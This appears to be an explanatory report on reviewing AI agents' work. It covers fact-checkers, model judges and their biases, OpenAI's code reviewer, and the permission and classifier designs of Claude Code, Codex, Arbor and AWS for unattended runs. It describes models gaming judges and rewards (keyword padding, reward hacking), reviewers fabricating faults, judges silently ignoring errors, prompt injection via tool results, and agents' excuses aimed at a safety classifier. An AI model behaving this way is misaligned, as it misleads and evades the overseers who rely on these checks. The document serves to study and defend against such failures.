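True claims can also lead to a false conclusion. A report may correctly state that car trips to school fell by 3% during the trial and that the city has many teenagers, then conclude, "Free bus travel for teenagers would probably reduce car traffic." It doesn't follow that traffic would fall noticeably, because school trips may be a small part of it and petrol prices may have risen in the same months. A checker that picks out numbers, dates and events will probably skip the conclusion because it contains none of these, even though the transport office will act on it.

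A checker can treat the conclusion as one more claim, and some of the errors that Huang and colleagues planted were faulty inferences like this. But it then has to judge whether the evidence as a whole justifies the conclusion, and it can't do that from any single source. To find the missing study, it would have to search for an answer to the transport office's original question instead of looking for evidence about sentences the agent has already written.

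## How reliable is a second model as reviewer of finished work?

A second model can be a useful reviewer when it can test the work, as with code, but it is much less reliable on long reports. In several tests from 2026, model judges agreed with experts, or noticed a planted fault, only about half the time. The reviewers in these tests judged finished work as a whole, unlike the fact-checking agents in the previous section, which check a report claim by claim.

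### The case for a separate reviewer

Finding a fault can take less work than producing something without faults. To write the report on free bus travel, the agent had to plan its searches, read many pages and weigh what it found. A reviewer can reject that report after finding just one serious fault, such as a conclusion about all car traffic drawn from data on school trips.

A separate call also has no task of its own to finish. The agent that wrote the report still has its earlier reasoning and an instruction to deliver in its context, so it may well repeat its mistakes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, told five research agents to reflect on their reports and revise them. Only one agent then covered clearly more of the required points, and for all four that cite sources, the sources supported a smaller share of the cited claims than before. This is evidence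 against self-review, though it doesn't prove that a fresh call would do better.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of gap between producing an answer and verifying it. In computational problems, a solution can be easier to check than to find. With facts, a model may recognise an answer that it can't recall. In matters of taste, it may recognise good prose that it couldn't write. Checking code mostly involves the first gap, while checking a research report involves all three.

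To study the second kind, Davidson and colleagues trained eight fairly small models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. But when the researchers changed an answer in the training data, the models gave the new answer when asked for it and still confirmed the old one when asked to verify it. A reviewer that relies on memory could likewise accept both $30 and $38 as the price of the youth bus pass.

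### How OpenAI's code reviewer works

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its coding agent. The reviewer examines pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that someone must accept before they take effect. The researchers work at OpenAI, so the company was evaluating its own product.

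Most earlier attempts gave the reviewer only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. This is fast, but the reviewer can't see how a change affects the rest of the program. For example, if a change makes a function return prices in cents instead of dollars, the new lines may be correct, but another file that still expects dollars will charge customers a hundred times too much.

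A reviewer with access to the whole repository, the folder that holds all the program's code, can look up every place that uses a given function. If it can also run the code, it can test a suspected fault before commenting and drop the comment if the test passes. OpenAI reports that with both kinds of access, GPT-5 caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms, and that training specifically for code review improved the results further.

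OpenAI chose precision over recall, accepting that the reviewer would miss some bugs so that more of its comments would be right. Its reason was that developers bypass a tool that makes too many wrong comments, and then it can't catch any bugs for them.

OpenAI makes the opposite choice for the automatic checks that grade code while a model is in training. These should catch as many errors as possible, because a false alarm doesn't waste anyone's time. They can also use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer of real work often has to guess what the developer intended. OpenAI therefore treats grading during training and reviewing real work as separate jobs.

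### When is a comment worth making?

Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for the value of a comment:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a serious bug now saves 60 minutes of later work, that a developer needs 5 minutes to check any comment, and that a false alarm costs another 10 minutes in lost concentration and trust. (These numbers are invented.)

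| Comment | Chance it is correct | Minutes saved if correct | Value in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable serious bug | 50% | 60 | 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 |
| Unlikely serious bug | 20% | 60 | 12 − 5 − 8 = −1 |
| Typo in a private notebook | 95% | 2 | 1.9 − 5 − 0.5 = −3.6 |

The reviewer should flag a serious bug if the comment has more than about a 21% chance of being right. It should never mention a typo, because reading the comment takes more time than the correction saves.

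The threshold for commenting depends heavily on the stakes. If a wrong figure in a published report would take 20 hours to correct, a comment is worth making once it has just over a 1% chance of being right. A gate on public reports should therefore allow far more false alarms than one on internal notes. In an unattended run, no person reads the comment, so a false alarm leads to another round of revision, in which the agent may do damage while fixing a fault that isn't there.

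The formula also needs an accurate estimate of P(correct). Models tend to overstate their confidence, according to earlier research cited in *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), so a developer would do better to estimate P(correct) from how often past comments of the same type were right.

### What happened in use

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely. Of these comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests.

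The reviewer would thus comment on 360 out of 1,000 pull requests by Codex. If each of those received one comment, the authors would change the code in about 166 cases and leave it unchanged in the other 194.

Whether the author changed the code is only an indirect measure of whether the comment was right. An author may change a harmless line to get rid of a comment, or ignore a real bug in a program that nobody will use again. Authors also often had Codex help with the change, so some changes may just be one model implementing another's suggestion.

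OpenAI considers the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code, which is a reasonable interpretation of 46% and 53%. But the difference could also mean that comments on Codex's work are more often wrong, or that people care less about code they didn't write.

None of these figures measures recall. The 640 pull requests without a comment may be sound or may contain bugs the reviewer missed. OpenAI says fewer accepted changes now need subsequent repairs, which would be better evidence, but it gives no number.

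### How much computing does a review need?

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI also tested the claim that checking work takes less compute than producing it. They collected bugs that an earlier review model had found and people had confirmed, then ran the newer reviewer on the same code with different limits on its reasoning. Even with a small fraction of the tokens the writing model had used, the reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs. More reasoning mostly reduced false alarms.

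As the limit tightened, however, recall fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that model-written code may be harder to verify. Another possible reason is that the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so the reviewer may miss a mistake for the same reason the writer made it.

The test set contained only known bugs, so it can't show whether new findings were right. An earlier reviewer had found every bug in the set, so they are the kind such models can find. Recall on all bugs, including those nobody has noticed, is probably lower.

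### What carries over to prose

A reviewing model benefits from seeing more context when it checks prose, as it does when it checks code. For a report, that context is the user's request, the sources and the agent's trace, which serve the same purpose as the repository in code review.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested the same judges with different inputs. On one collection of labeled claims, three judges scored 57–59% without the source document and 78–80% with it, where guessing would score 50%. Using the most expensive judge, which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, did not make up for a missing source. The researchers work for Hosho, an AI company, but they used public test sets and reported that most of their numerical predictions had failed.

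In one example, a system was asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house, and it answered that the passages it had retrieved didn't give the cost. A judge that read only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts, since admitting ignorance seems careful. When the same judge was also given the passages, it found that one of them included a price range.

Prose also has no full equivalent of a code test that passes or fails. Researchers therefore compare model judges with experts, who often disagree among themselves. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Allen Institute for AI, had experts compare research reports in pairs. The model judge agreed with an expert in 51.6% of comparisons, and two experts agreed with each other in 55.0%. Ties were allowed, so random guessing would agree with an expert less than 50% of the time.

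The judge therefore did almost as well as a second expert, though that is a low standard here. It agreed more with people judging questions near their own field (65.0%) than with people judging questions they had written about their own research (57.3%), although these samples were small. It was better at ranking whole systems than at comparing individual reports, but a gate checks one report at a time, so the weaker result on individual reports is the relevant one.

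Two studies are more favourable. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 58% of the time, but the comparison used only ten pairs of reports. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports that annotators found 97.5% of a judge's scores and explanations reasonable. However, the annotators saw the judge's reasoning, and approving a plausible explanation is much easier than grading a report independently.

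The broadest test, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It compared model judges with expert verdicts on research reports, surveys, stories and other long texts. Average accuracy across 32 combinations of model and method was 56%, and the best combination reached 67%. Written criteria raised accuracy from 55% to 71% on one set of research reports, but only from 42% to 48% on another.

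### Finding a planted fault

Agreement with experts is an imprecise measure because the experts may be wrong. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting one fault in a report and having a judge score the original and the damaged version separately. The judge succeeded if it gave the original a higher score.

The best judge, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored the faulty version lower than the sound one for 47.5% of the reports. Equal scores counted as failures, which is how a judge could do worse than a coin toss. This standard is reasonable for a gate, since a reviewer that gives both versions 4 out of 5 hasn't reacted to the fault.

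Judges did better when they scored a report in pieces:

| Judge | Whole report | Piece by piece |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.5% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 34.0% |

A reviewer model that judges a long report as a whole can miss a fault in one part of it. Other faults, such as drifting away from the question, show up only in the whole report, so a careful gate would check both the individual parts and the whole. Newer models may score higher than those tested.

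A capable model can also avoid an error without reporting it. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), eight models acted as judges in court cases where a lawyer's argument contained a planted error. They adopted the error in 2.9% of their rulings but openly corrected it in only 9%. Telling them that correction was their duty raised the correction rate to 25%, and for Claude Opus 5 from 53% to 84%. A reviewer that silently ignores an error is no use as a gate, because the error stays in the report, so the developer should ask it to list every error it finds.

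### What sways a model judge

Model judges often favour their own writing. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured this bias on tasks where a program could establish the right verdict. The program's verdict matters because, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out, a judge may prefer its own answers simply because they are better.

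Self-preference remained even with objective criteria. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as an unrelated model's. GPT-5 judged about 97% of the tests correctly overall, so these mistakes were rare, but they are the ones that matter when a model reviews its own work. On medical answers, which were graded on more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points.

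The effect varies a lot between models. *UDA* (2025) found that some judges underrate their own answers, with differences ranging from −38% to +90%. Pombal and colleagues also tried a majority vote of five models from different companies, which reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

The evidence on length is mixed. Earlier studies summarised in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that judges can favour wordy answers. Chen, Dong and colleagues found no general tendency for judges to do worse on longer texts, but they describe a case where length inflated a judge's score. A user had asked how to simulate an electric field when the orientation of a molecule is uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens but spent only a few sentences on that problem. The judge gave it 9.26, and the human score was 5.87.

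Confident wording can raise a judge's score even more. *OPD Before RL* (2026) examined a trained model's answers that asserted their own correctness. The judge gave them an average score of 0.83, which fell to 0.42 when it was told not to reward such claims. Judges can also fail to notice when a rewrite removes uncertainty. In *FACTWASH* (2026), a judge checked rewritten notes that presented hearsay as fact, as when "a resident thinks the pass costs $38" becomes "the pass costs $38". It missed 14 of the 20 notes that a person had marked as misleading, often because the core fact was still there.

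Many judges are also too generous. When Huang and colleagues tested DeepResearchGuard, their model judge gave 30 reports an average of 4.48 out of 5, while people gave them 4.04. A higher pass mark could correct a constant difference like this, but it wouldn't help when the judge misses weaknesses. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o, now an old model, graded answers to a Polish legal exam. It roughly matched the examiners on style but missed most of the legal weaknesses they had found.

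Reviewers can invent faults as well. *When Auditors Fabricate* describes a model that had to find planted errors in large batches of documents. It returned tables with page numbers and quotations for items, such as a "telepathic squirrel", that appeared in none of the documents. A gate can catch this fairly easily by requiring the reviewer to quote the faulty passage and having an ordinary program search the report for the quotation.

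### Revising against the same reviewer

A gate that returns work for revision can make it worse. Kumar and colleagues had a model answer requests with precise requirements, such as a word limit, that a program could check. Before revision, the answers met 84% of the requirements. After one round, the results depended on the feedback:

| Feedback to the model | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| From a judge that had only the answer | 70% |
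| None, just an instruction to revise | 87% |
| From a judge that also had the requirements | 88% |
| An exact list of the failures | 90% |

The judge without the requirements criticized parts of the answers that were correct, and the model changed them. The revisions fixed 90 failures but broke 331 requirements that the answers had already met. On a smaller set of answers, three rounds of review and revision lowered the score from 85% to 68%. A judge that had the user's request but not the detailed requirements did nearly as much harm as one that had only the answer. A company could easily make this mistake by giving its reviewer the report and the question but not the company's own instructions to the agent.

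Revising a report in response to accurate feedback can also damage it. The 2025 research agents tested by Chen, Li and colleagues made over 90% of the changes that simulated users asked for, but each revision damaged on average 16–28% of the required content that the report had already covered. Neither better prompts nor a dedicated revising agent solved the problem. A gate should therefore check the whole report again after each revision and keep the earlier version in case it was better.

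Repeated revision also favors whatever raises the reviewer's score, even if it doesn't improve the work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that automatically rewrote an agent's prompt to improve its scores. The judge gave weight to certain keywords, so the system changed the prompt to make the agent begin every explanation with a paragraph full of them. The scores rose, although the paragraph added nothing to the explanations.

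Training against a judge is riskier because a model can absorb such habits permanently. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

A model in training can raise its score by writing better or by exploiting the judge's bias. To tell which is happening, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model's answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A fixed bias would inflate the training judge's scores by a constant amount. If those scores instead rise while the stronger judge's scores fall, the model is learning to please the training judge.

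A better judge doesn't make review fully reliable. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model beat its untrained version when strong judges applied a list of criteria, but lost when similar judges compared overall quality. The criteria rewarded certain content but didn't cover faults such as irrelevance and padding.

OpenAI is aware of this risk because it uses the same model to write and review code. It compares how often review comments lead to changes in Codex's code and in human-written code, but admits that it has no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to evade its own checks. For a report gate, it is sensible to have a model from another company do the last check and to keep its comments from the writing agent.

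### What a clean review is worth

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk", because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 reports contain a serious error, and that a reviewer stops half of these and 10% of the sound reports. It passes 820 reports, and 100 of them, or 12%, still contain a serious error. (These rates are invented, but catching half would be a good result by the standards of the tests above.)

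Suppose that before the company installed the reviewer, readers caught 40% of the faulty reports, which left 120. If they keep reading as carefully, the reviewer and the readers together leave 60, assuming that they miss errors independently. If the readers stop checking because the report has passed, 100 remain, a reduction of 20 instead of 60. If readers had been catching more than half and then stopped checking, more faulty reports would get through than with no reviewer.

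Readers are probably most likely to defer to the reviewer on subjects they know less well. When Hwang and colleagues had experts reconsider their disagreements with the judge about whether passages were relevant, those working near their field switched to the judge's answer more often than those working on their own research questions. A product can make deference less likely by replacing "passed review" with a short account of the review, such as "The reviewer compared 38 of the report's 41 citations with their sources and did not open the spreadsheet."

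## How do designs treat interactive and unattended runs differently?

Designs differ mainly in what happens when a check needs an answer only a person can give. With a user present, the product can stop and ask. In an unattended run, it has to follow a rule set in advance, such as denying the action, holding the output or carrying on after a delay. Most of the products described here deny a doubtful action when nobody answers, but they rarely check the finished report.

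### What a present user adds

In the imaginary run on free bus travel, the transport office's spreadsheet never loaded. If an employee had been at the screen, the agent could have reported the failure, and the employee could have attached the file again. The employee could also have explained that the office cares most about traffic around schools, or rejected a draft that relied on a single trial. Any of these would have taken a few minutes. An agent running alone overnight needs an instruction written beforehand, for example to leave out the passenger figures and note that the file did not open.

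An unattended run may also send its output to other people or programs before anybody has read it. A scheduled job may email a report to twenty people, or save it where another program picks it up, whereas an interactive user normally reads a report before passing it on.

A check that asks the user a question can stop an unattended run. On 3 November 2026, Anthropic added a check to Claude Code, its coding agent, that asked the user before a web request or shell command sent the account's email address over the network. Scheduled runs stopped at the prompt because nobody was there to answer it. Six days later, Anthropic changed the check to refuse one narrow kind of command without asking and let the others continue.

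### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code runs commands and edits files on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes that determine what Claude Code can do without asking. In Manual mode, it must ask before doing anything other than reading. The least restrictive mode runs nearly everything unchecked, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines.

Auto mode lies between these. A separate model, the classifier, decides whether a risky action may run, so the user gets far fewer prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview for customers on one type of plan. By November 2026 it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

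Claude Code checks actions in a fixed order. It first applies the user's rules, which can allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt. It then lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder. Nearly everything else, including running shell commands and launching helper agents, goes to the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from simple lookups) and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains why it does not receive the agent's own prose or the results of its tool calls. The agent's prose could include a persuasive excuse, such as a claim that the user had already approved the action, and the classifier might accept it. Tool results can contain hostile instructions from a web page or file, and withholding the results keeps those instructions from reaching the classifier.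 If the agent follows an instruction on a web page to upload a file of passwords, the classifier can still block the upload because the user never asked for it.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. When it also received the prose and the tool results, it got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Even with the chosen design, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't check whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up.

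These inputs suit an action check but would be a poor basis for a quality gate. A gate needs the tool results to detect that the spreadsheet never loaded. In auto mode, the agent could save the bus report with all six defects in the project folder, because edits there skip the classifier.

When the agent sends the report, the action check also works as a safety gate. The classifier's default rules block sensitive details in anything the agent sends to other people or publishes, unless the user authorised those details for that recipient. Emailing the report is a tool call, so the classifier receives the text and might block the email because it contains the mother's home address.

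### Permission given in advance

A user can clear many of the classifier's blocks by approving the action in the conversation, but the approval has to be specific. "You can force-push" is not enough, because it doesn't name the branch whose history the agent would overwrite. An interactive user can name the branch after the block, but in an unattended run the user has to name it in the original request, and so must predict which actions the classifier will block.

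Users can also forbid actions in conversation, for example by writing "don't push". The classifier rereads the conversation at each check and blocks any action they forbade. However, Claude Code condenses long conversations and may remove the message that set the limit, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen. Fixed rules are probably most important for overnight runs, which can be long and have nobody there to repeat the instruction.

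Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, although Claude still asks when the user's request depends on it. So Claude may ask fewer questions than the user expects, even in an interactive run.

### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. Anthropic calls this "deny-and-continue". In most sessions, the reason is now just the name of the rule. The classifier sometimes misses unsafe actions or blocks safe ones. When it blocks a safe action, the agent usually has to retry once, but the run continues.

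Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, trigger a fallback. In an interactive session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

Anthropic has changed the rule for unattended runs. In the original design of March 2026, Claude Code ended the run at this point because there was nobody to ask. According to the documentation of November 2026, the blocked action doesn't run, but Claude keeps working.

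Both versions fail closed for the action, but they affect the report differently. Ending the run probably leaves no finished report, which somebody will notice in the morning. Carrying on may produce a report that lacks whatever the blocked action would have supplied. For example, if the classifier blocks the agent from installing a program it needs to open the spreadsheet, the agent may finish the report without the passenger counts and not mention the gap. A developer who runs Claude Code overnight should save the list of blocked actions with the report.

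Claude Code also treats a missing verdict as a denial, so the action doesn't run if the classifier's reply is unreadable or the server running the check times out. When the server makes the checks, Claude Code can stop the turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict.

### Stricter defaults when nobody is there

By default, an unattended run of Claude Code starts in Manual mode rather than auto mode. Claude Code then denies every call that needs approval unless the developer has set up a rule or program to approve it. An agent therefore has more freedom by default when a user is present, which seems sensible because the user can interrupt a run that is going wrong.

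Developers can make the denials explicit with a mode called dontAsk. It denies every call that would normally prompt the user, with a few exceptions for software add-ons, and also denies Claude's tool for asking the user a question. The run therefore never waits for input, which suits automated jobs with a short list of permitted commands.

A terminal can also be open with nobody at it. If the agent in auto mode tries to delete something critical, such as the user's home folder, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. Pressing any key stops the countdown. If the time runs out, Claude Code denies the command and tells the agent what to do instead. After three unanswered prompts, it in effect treats the run as unattended for these deletions, denying them immediately until the user sends a new message.

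Some checks still fail open when no user is present. In auto mode, Claude Code asks an interactive user for permission the first time the agent uses a file tool to read something outside the project folder. In a non-interactive run, it skips the question and the read goes ahead, so the file's contents may end up in the report. Developers can turn on a setting that blocks such reads.

Developers' own checks were another weak point. Anthropic's Agent SDK lets a developer write a function that decides whether to allow an action before it runs. If that function failed, the action went ahead. Since 3 November 2026, developers have had the option to block the action instead. Blocking is the safer choice when the function checks a report before the agent emails it, because otherwise a bug in the function can release the report.

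### When a helper agent reports back

The closest thing to an output gate in auto mode is the check on helper agents, which Anthropic calls subagents. The main agent can give a subagent part of the task, such as finding trials of free bus travel in other cities. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and final report before the main agent reads the report. One purpose is to catch a subagent that began harmlessly but then followed hostile instructions on a web page.

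Claude Code delivers a subagent's report whether or not a user is present, even if the classifier flags the work or is unavailable. The report has a security warning at the top if the work was flagged, or a note to verify the work before acting on it if the classifier was unavailable.

This preserves any good work the subagent did, and the warning may be enough if the main agent acts on it. But the main agent is also a model, and it could copy the subagent's findings into its final report without the warning, with nobody watching in an unattended run. Also, the classifier checks for security problems, so a subagent that invented a bus trial would probably get no warning.

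If a server error cuts off a response in Claude Code, an interactive user gets a notice that the text may be incomplete and can tell Claude to continue. In a non-interactive run, Claude Code may send that instruction itself, according to Anthropic. This helps when a report stops mid-sentence, but it doesn't check the text that did arrive.

### Codex and its reviewer

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and which network connections it can make. On a developer's own computer, the usual settings let it write only in the project folder and turn off network access for its commands. When it needs to go beyond these limits, it requests approval.

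OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an option that sends approval requests to a reviewer agent instead of the user. This is another action check, and it covers only actions that need approval, so Codex can write a faulty report in the project folder without any review.

The reviewer receives more than Anthropic's classifier does. It sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results, but not the agent's private reasoning. It can also do read-only lookups, so it may be able to tell whether a job number came from a real list. However, this access also lets text from a hostile web page reach the reviewer. An outside test commissioned by Anthropic favoured Anthropic's design, but it doesn't isolate the effect of how much information the checker receives.

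After a denial, the agent has to find a much safer approach or stop and ask the user. Three consecutive denials, or ten within the last fifty reviews, end the turn. A user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the retry goes through the reviewer again. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the action doesn't run if the review fails. It also doesn't run if the review times out, although Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is dangerous.

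Auto-review applies only when approvals are interactive, which here means the settings allow Codex to request them. The user doesn't have to be present, because the reviewer can answer the requests. If the developer sets approvals to "never", Codex makes no requests, so there is nothing to review.

How safe "never" is depends on the sandbox. For automated jobs, OpenAI lists a setup that combines "never" with a read-only sandbox, which lets the agent read files and do little else. Without a sandbox, "never" lets the agent run any command without approval, and OpenAI marks that combination as not recommended. The two runs look alike to the user because no prompts appear in either. A developer who wants something in between can keep some kinds of prompt and have Codex reject the others automatically.

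These rules come from OpenAI's May 2026 documentation. Some details may have changed since then, because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review that summer, as Anthropic noted when it published the test.

### Arbor continues without an answer

Arbor is a research agent from RUC-NLPIR, a group at Renmin University of China. Its optional gates check research ideas, not commands or finished reports. RUC-NLPIR's *Interaction Modes (Human-in-the-Loop)* describes four settings, and in the default one Arbor never pauses. In "direction" mode it pauses for the user to say where to explore next, and in "review" mode it pauses for the user to approve or edit each idea before Arbor tests it. "Collaborative" mode combines the two.

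Another option, meant for unattended runs, makes each gate wait for a limited time and then continue without an answer. The gate fails open, so an idea that nobody read goes ahead as if the user had approved it.

Failing open is reasonable here because a bad idea mostly wastes computing time, while waiting until morning for an answer would waste the whole night. The same rule would be bad for a gate on outgoing reports, because a report that nobody had read would go out whenever the user didn't respond. Even in Arbor, a user who returns to a finished "review" run should be able to see which ideas they approved and which went ahead after a timeout.

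### Approval by the user or by somebody else

*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, distinguishes between asking the user to check an agent's action and asking a separate reviewer later, and describes methods for both. AWS includes external communications, such as emailing a report, among the operations that need stricter approval.

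When a user is present, the simplest method is confirmation. The agent pauses before it uses a particular function, and the application shows the user the function's name and inputs and asks for a yes or no. With "return of control", the application receives the function call and can check, change or reject it. In both cases, the developer's application has to handle a user who doesn't answer.

For a separate reviewer, AWS suggests a workflow service called Step Functions. The process has four steps:

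1. The workflow pauses and issues a token, a code that identifies the waiting job.
2. An approval application receives the token and shows the case to a reviewer.
3. The reviewer decides, and the application returns the decision with the token.
4. The workflow continues or stops. If no decision arrives in time, it moves to an escalation step.

The escalation step can notify a second reviewer or a manager, or apply a fallback. AWS says the fallback should typically block the operation. The design fails closed only if the developer has set a time limit and written the fallback. AWS lists approval steps without a time limit as a common mistake, because the agent can wait forever.

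Someone who reviews the report later has not followed the run, so they need more information than the user would. AWS tells developers to save the agent's reasoning, its data sources, the proposed action and the possible consequences before they notify the reviewer. For the bus report, the developer should also save the record showing that the spreadsheet failed to load.

AWS also warns against letting a language model alone decide which cases need a person. If the model has read the same untrusted web pages as the agent, hostile text on one of them could make it wrongly classify a case as low-risk. AWS therefore gives the final decision to fixed rules. A rule that sends every external email to a reviewer is crude, but text on a web page can't create an exception to it.

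Long waits also cause technical problems. In one AWS service, a badly written program stops answering health checks while it waits for a reviewer, and the service ends the session after 15 minutes. Cloudflare's guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes approvals that can wait for months or years without keeping an agent running.

Cloudflare's example waits seven days for approval of an expense claim. If the time runs out, the code reports that it is escalating to a manager and then stops with an error. The expense isn't processed, so the example fails closed, but a developer who copies the code unchanged may end up with an unapproved claim that the manager never heard about. Other sample code has steps for sending a reminder after four hours and escalating after 24, but both steps only write to a log, and the developer has to add the real messages.

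### What happens when nobody answers

The table compares the main cases.

| Event | What the check covers | User present | Unattended run | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code needs approval in Manual mode | Action | Asks the user | Denies it unless approved in advance | Closed |
| Claude Code's classifier reaches 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total | Action | Goes back to asking the user | Denies the action and continues the run | Closed |
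| Claude Code's classifier gives no verdict | Action | Denies it | Denies it | Closed |
| Claude makes its first read outside the project folder in auto mode | Action | Asks the user | Allows it | Open |
| Claude Code's classifier flags a subagent's report | Actions and text | Delivers it to the main agent with a warning | Does the same | Open |
| Codex's reviewer fails or times out | Action | Does not run the action | With approvals set to "never", no reviewer | Closed |
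| Arbor reaches a review gate | Research idea | Waits for the user | Continues after a timeout, if set to do so | Open |
| An approver does not respond on AWS | Action | Leaves it to the application | Escalates, then typically blocks | Closed, if the developer follows the advice |

The action checks mostly fail closed, while the checks on ideas and on a subagent's text fail open. One likely reason is that blocking an action does little harm, since the agent can often find another way, while withholding a subagent's report can waste an hour of work. None of the rows for Claude Code, Codex or Arbor covers the final report as it reaches the user.

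### Unattended work with attended delivery

An agent can work unattended and still deliver its results to a person who reviews them. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, describes starting an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. In the morning he had three pull requests to accept or reject, so he could catch a mistake the agent made overnight before it did any harm.

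Adobe uses a similar arrangement for the pricing and promotional pages on its website, which cover more than 90 countries. Agents build and check the pages in auto mode, and engineers review the finished pull requests.

Several of these users are stricter about work that goes to other people. When Claude reviews a colleague's pull request, Zhou turns auto mode off and reads each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails. At the software company Gusto, unattended jobs compile daily notes from several work tools. An error in an email to a client may be harder to correct than one in someone's own notes.

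Before auto mode existed, Zhou began building a system with a person on call. A small model approved the routine actions, about 90% of them, and sent the sensitive ones to Slack for someone to judge. A person can stay involved in a long run this way without watching it, but someone has to be awake to answer.

Anthropic, which sells the product, published these customer stories, and they don't give the share of overnight work that reviewers rejected. Nuro's agents also try to improve a measured score, so they can tell during the night whether a change helped. Most reports have no such score, so the bus agent could not have used one at 2 a.m. to discover that it had missed the largest study.

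Attended delivery of a report requires little new software. The agent saves its draft in a folder that only the reviewer can open, and a fixed rule prevents the agent from sending email or publishing anything. The reviewer releases the report in the morning.

### When is it worth holding a report?

Suppose that a company's agent produces 1,000 reports and 50 are defective. A gate has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 4%. (These numbers and the costs below are invented.)

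| | Gate holds | Gate delivers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 defective reports | 40 | 10 |
| 950 good reports | 38 | 912 |

About 51% of the held reports are defective (40 of 78), compared with 1.1% of the delivered ones (10 of 922). Whether this is a good result depends on how much harm is done by holding a sound report and by delivering a defective one.

Let H be the cost of holding a good report and R the cost of releasing a bad one. If the probability that a report is defective is p, the expected costs are:

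cost of holding = (1 − p) × H

cost of releasing = p × R

Holding is cheaper when (1 − p) × H is less than p × R. Adding p × H to both sides gives H < p × (H + R), so the rule is:

hold when p > H / (H + R)

If a mistaken hold wastes 10 minutes and a mistaken release wastes 90, the company should hold any report with more than a 10% chance of being defective. If both figures double, the total time lost also doubles, but the threshold stays at 10% because it depends only on the ratio between them.

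Blocking a good report and passing a bad one can both do more harm when no user is present. A user who is present can read the gate's objection and release a good report in two minutes. In an unattended run, the blocked report may miss a deadline and leave the next program in the chain without input. If the gate passes a bad report, a user may notice the error before acting on it, but an unattended job may already have sent the report to clients.

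The next table gives three situations, with times in minutes. The last three columns show the total time lost across all 1,000 reports if the company delivers everything, follows the gate, or holds everything for a person to check.

| Situation | H | R | Threshold | Deliver all | Follow the gate | Hold all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User is present | 2 | 20 | 9.1% | 1,000 | 276 | 1,900 |
| Report goes straight to clients, who need it that night | 30 | 1,200 | 2.4% | 60,000 | 13,140 | 28,500 |
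| Report is for clients, but can wait for an employee in the morning | 2 | 1,200 | 0.17% | 60,000 | 12,076 | 1,900 |

In the first two situations, following the gate gives the lowest expected loss. In the third, even a report that passed the gate has a 1.1% chance of being defective, which is above the threshold, so the company should hold every report until the employee has read it. Attended delivery makes sense here because nobody needs the report before morning, so holding it does little harm, while releasing a defective report would do a lot.

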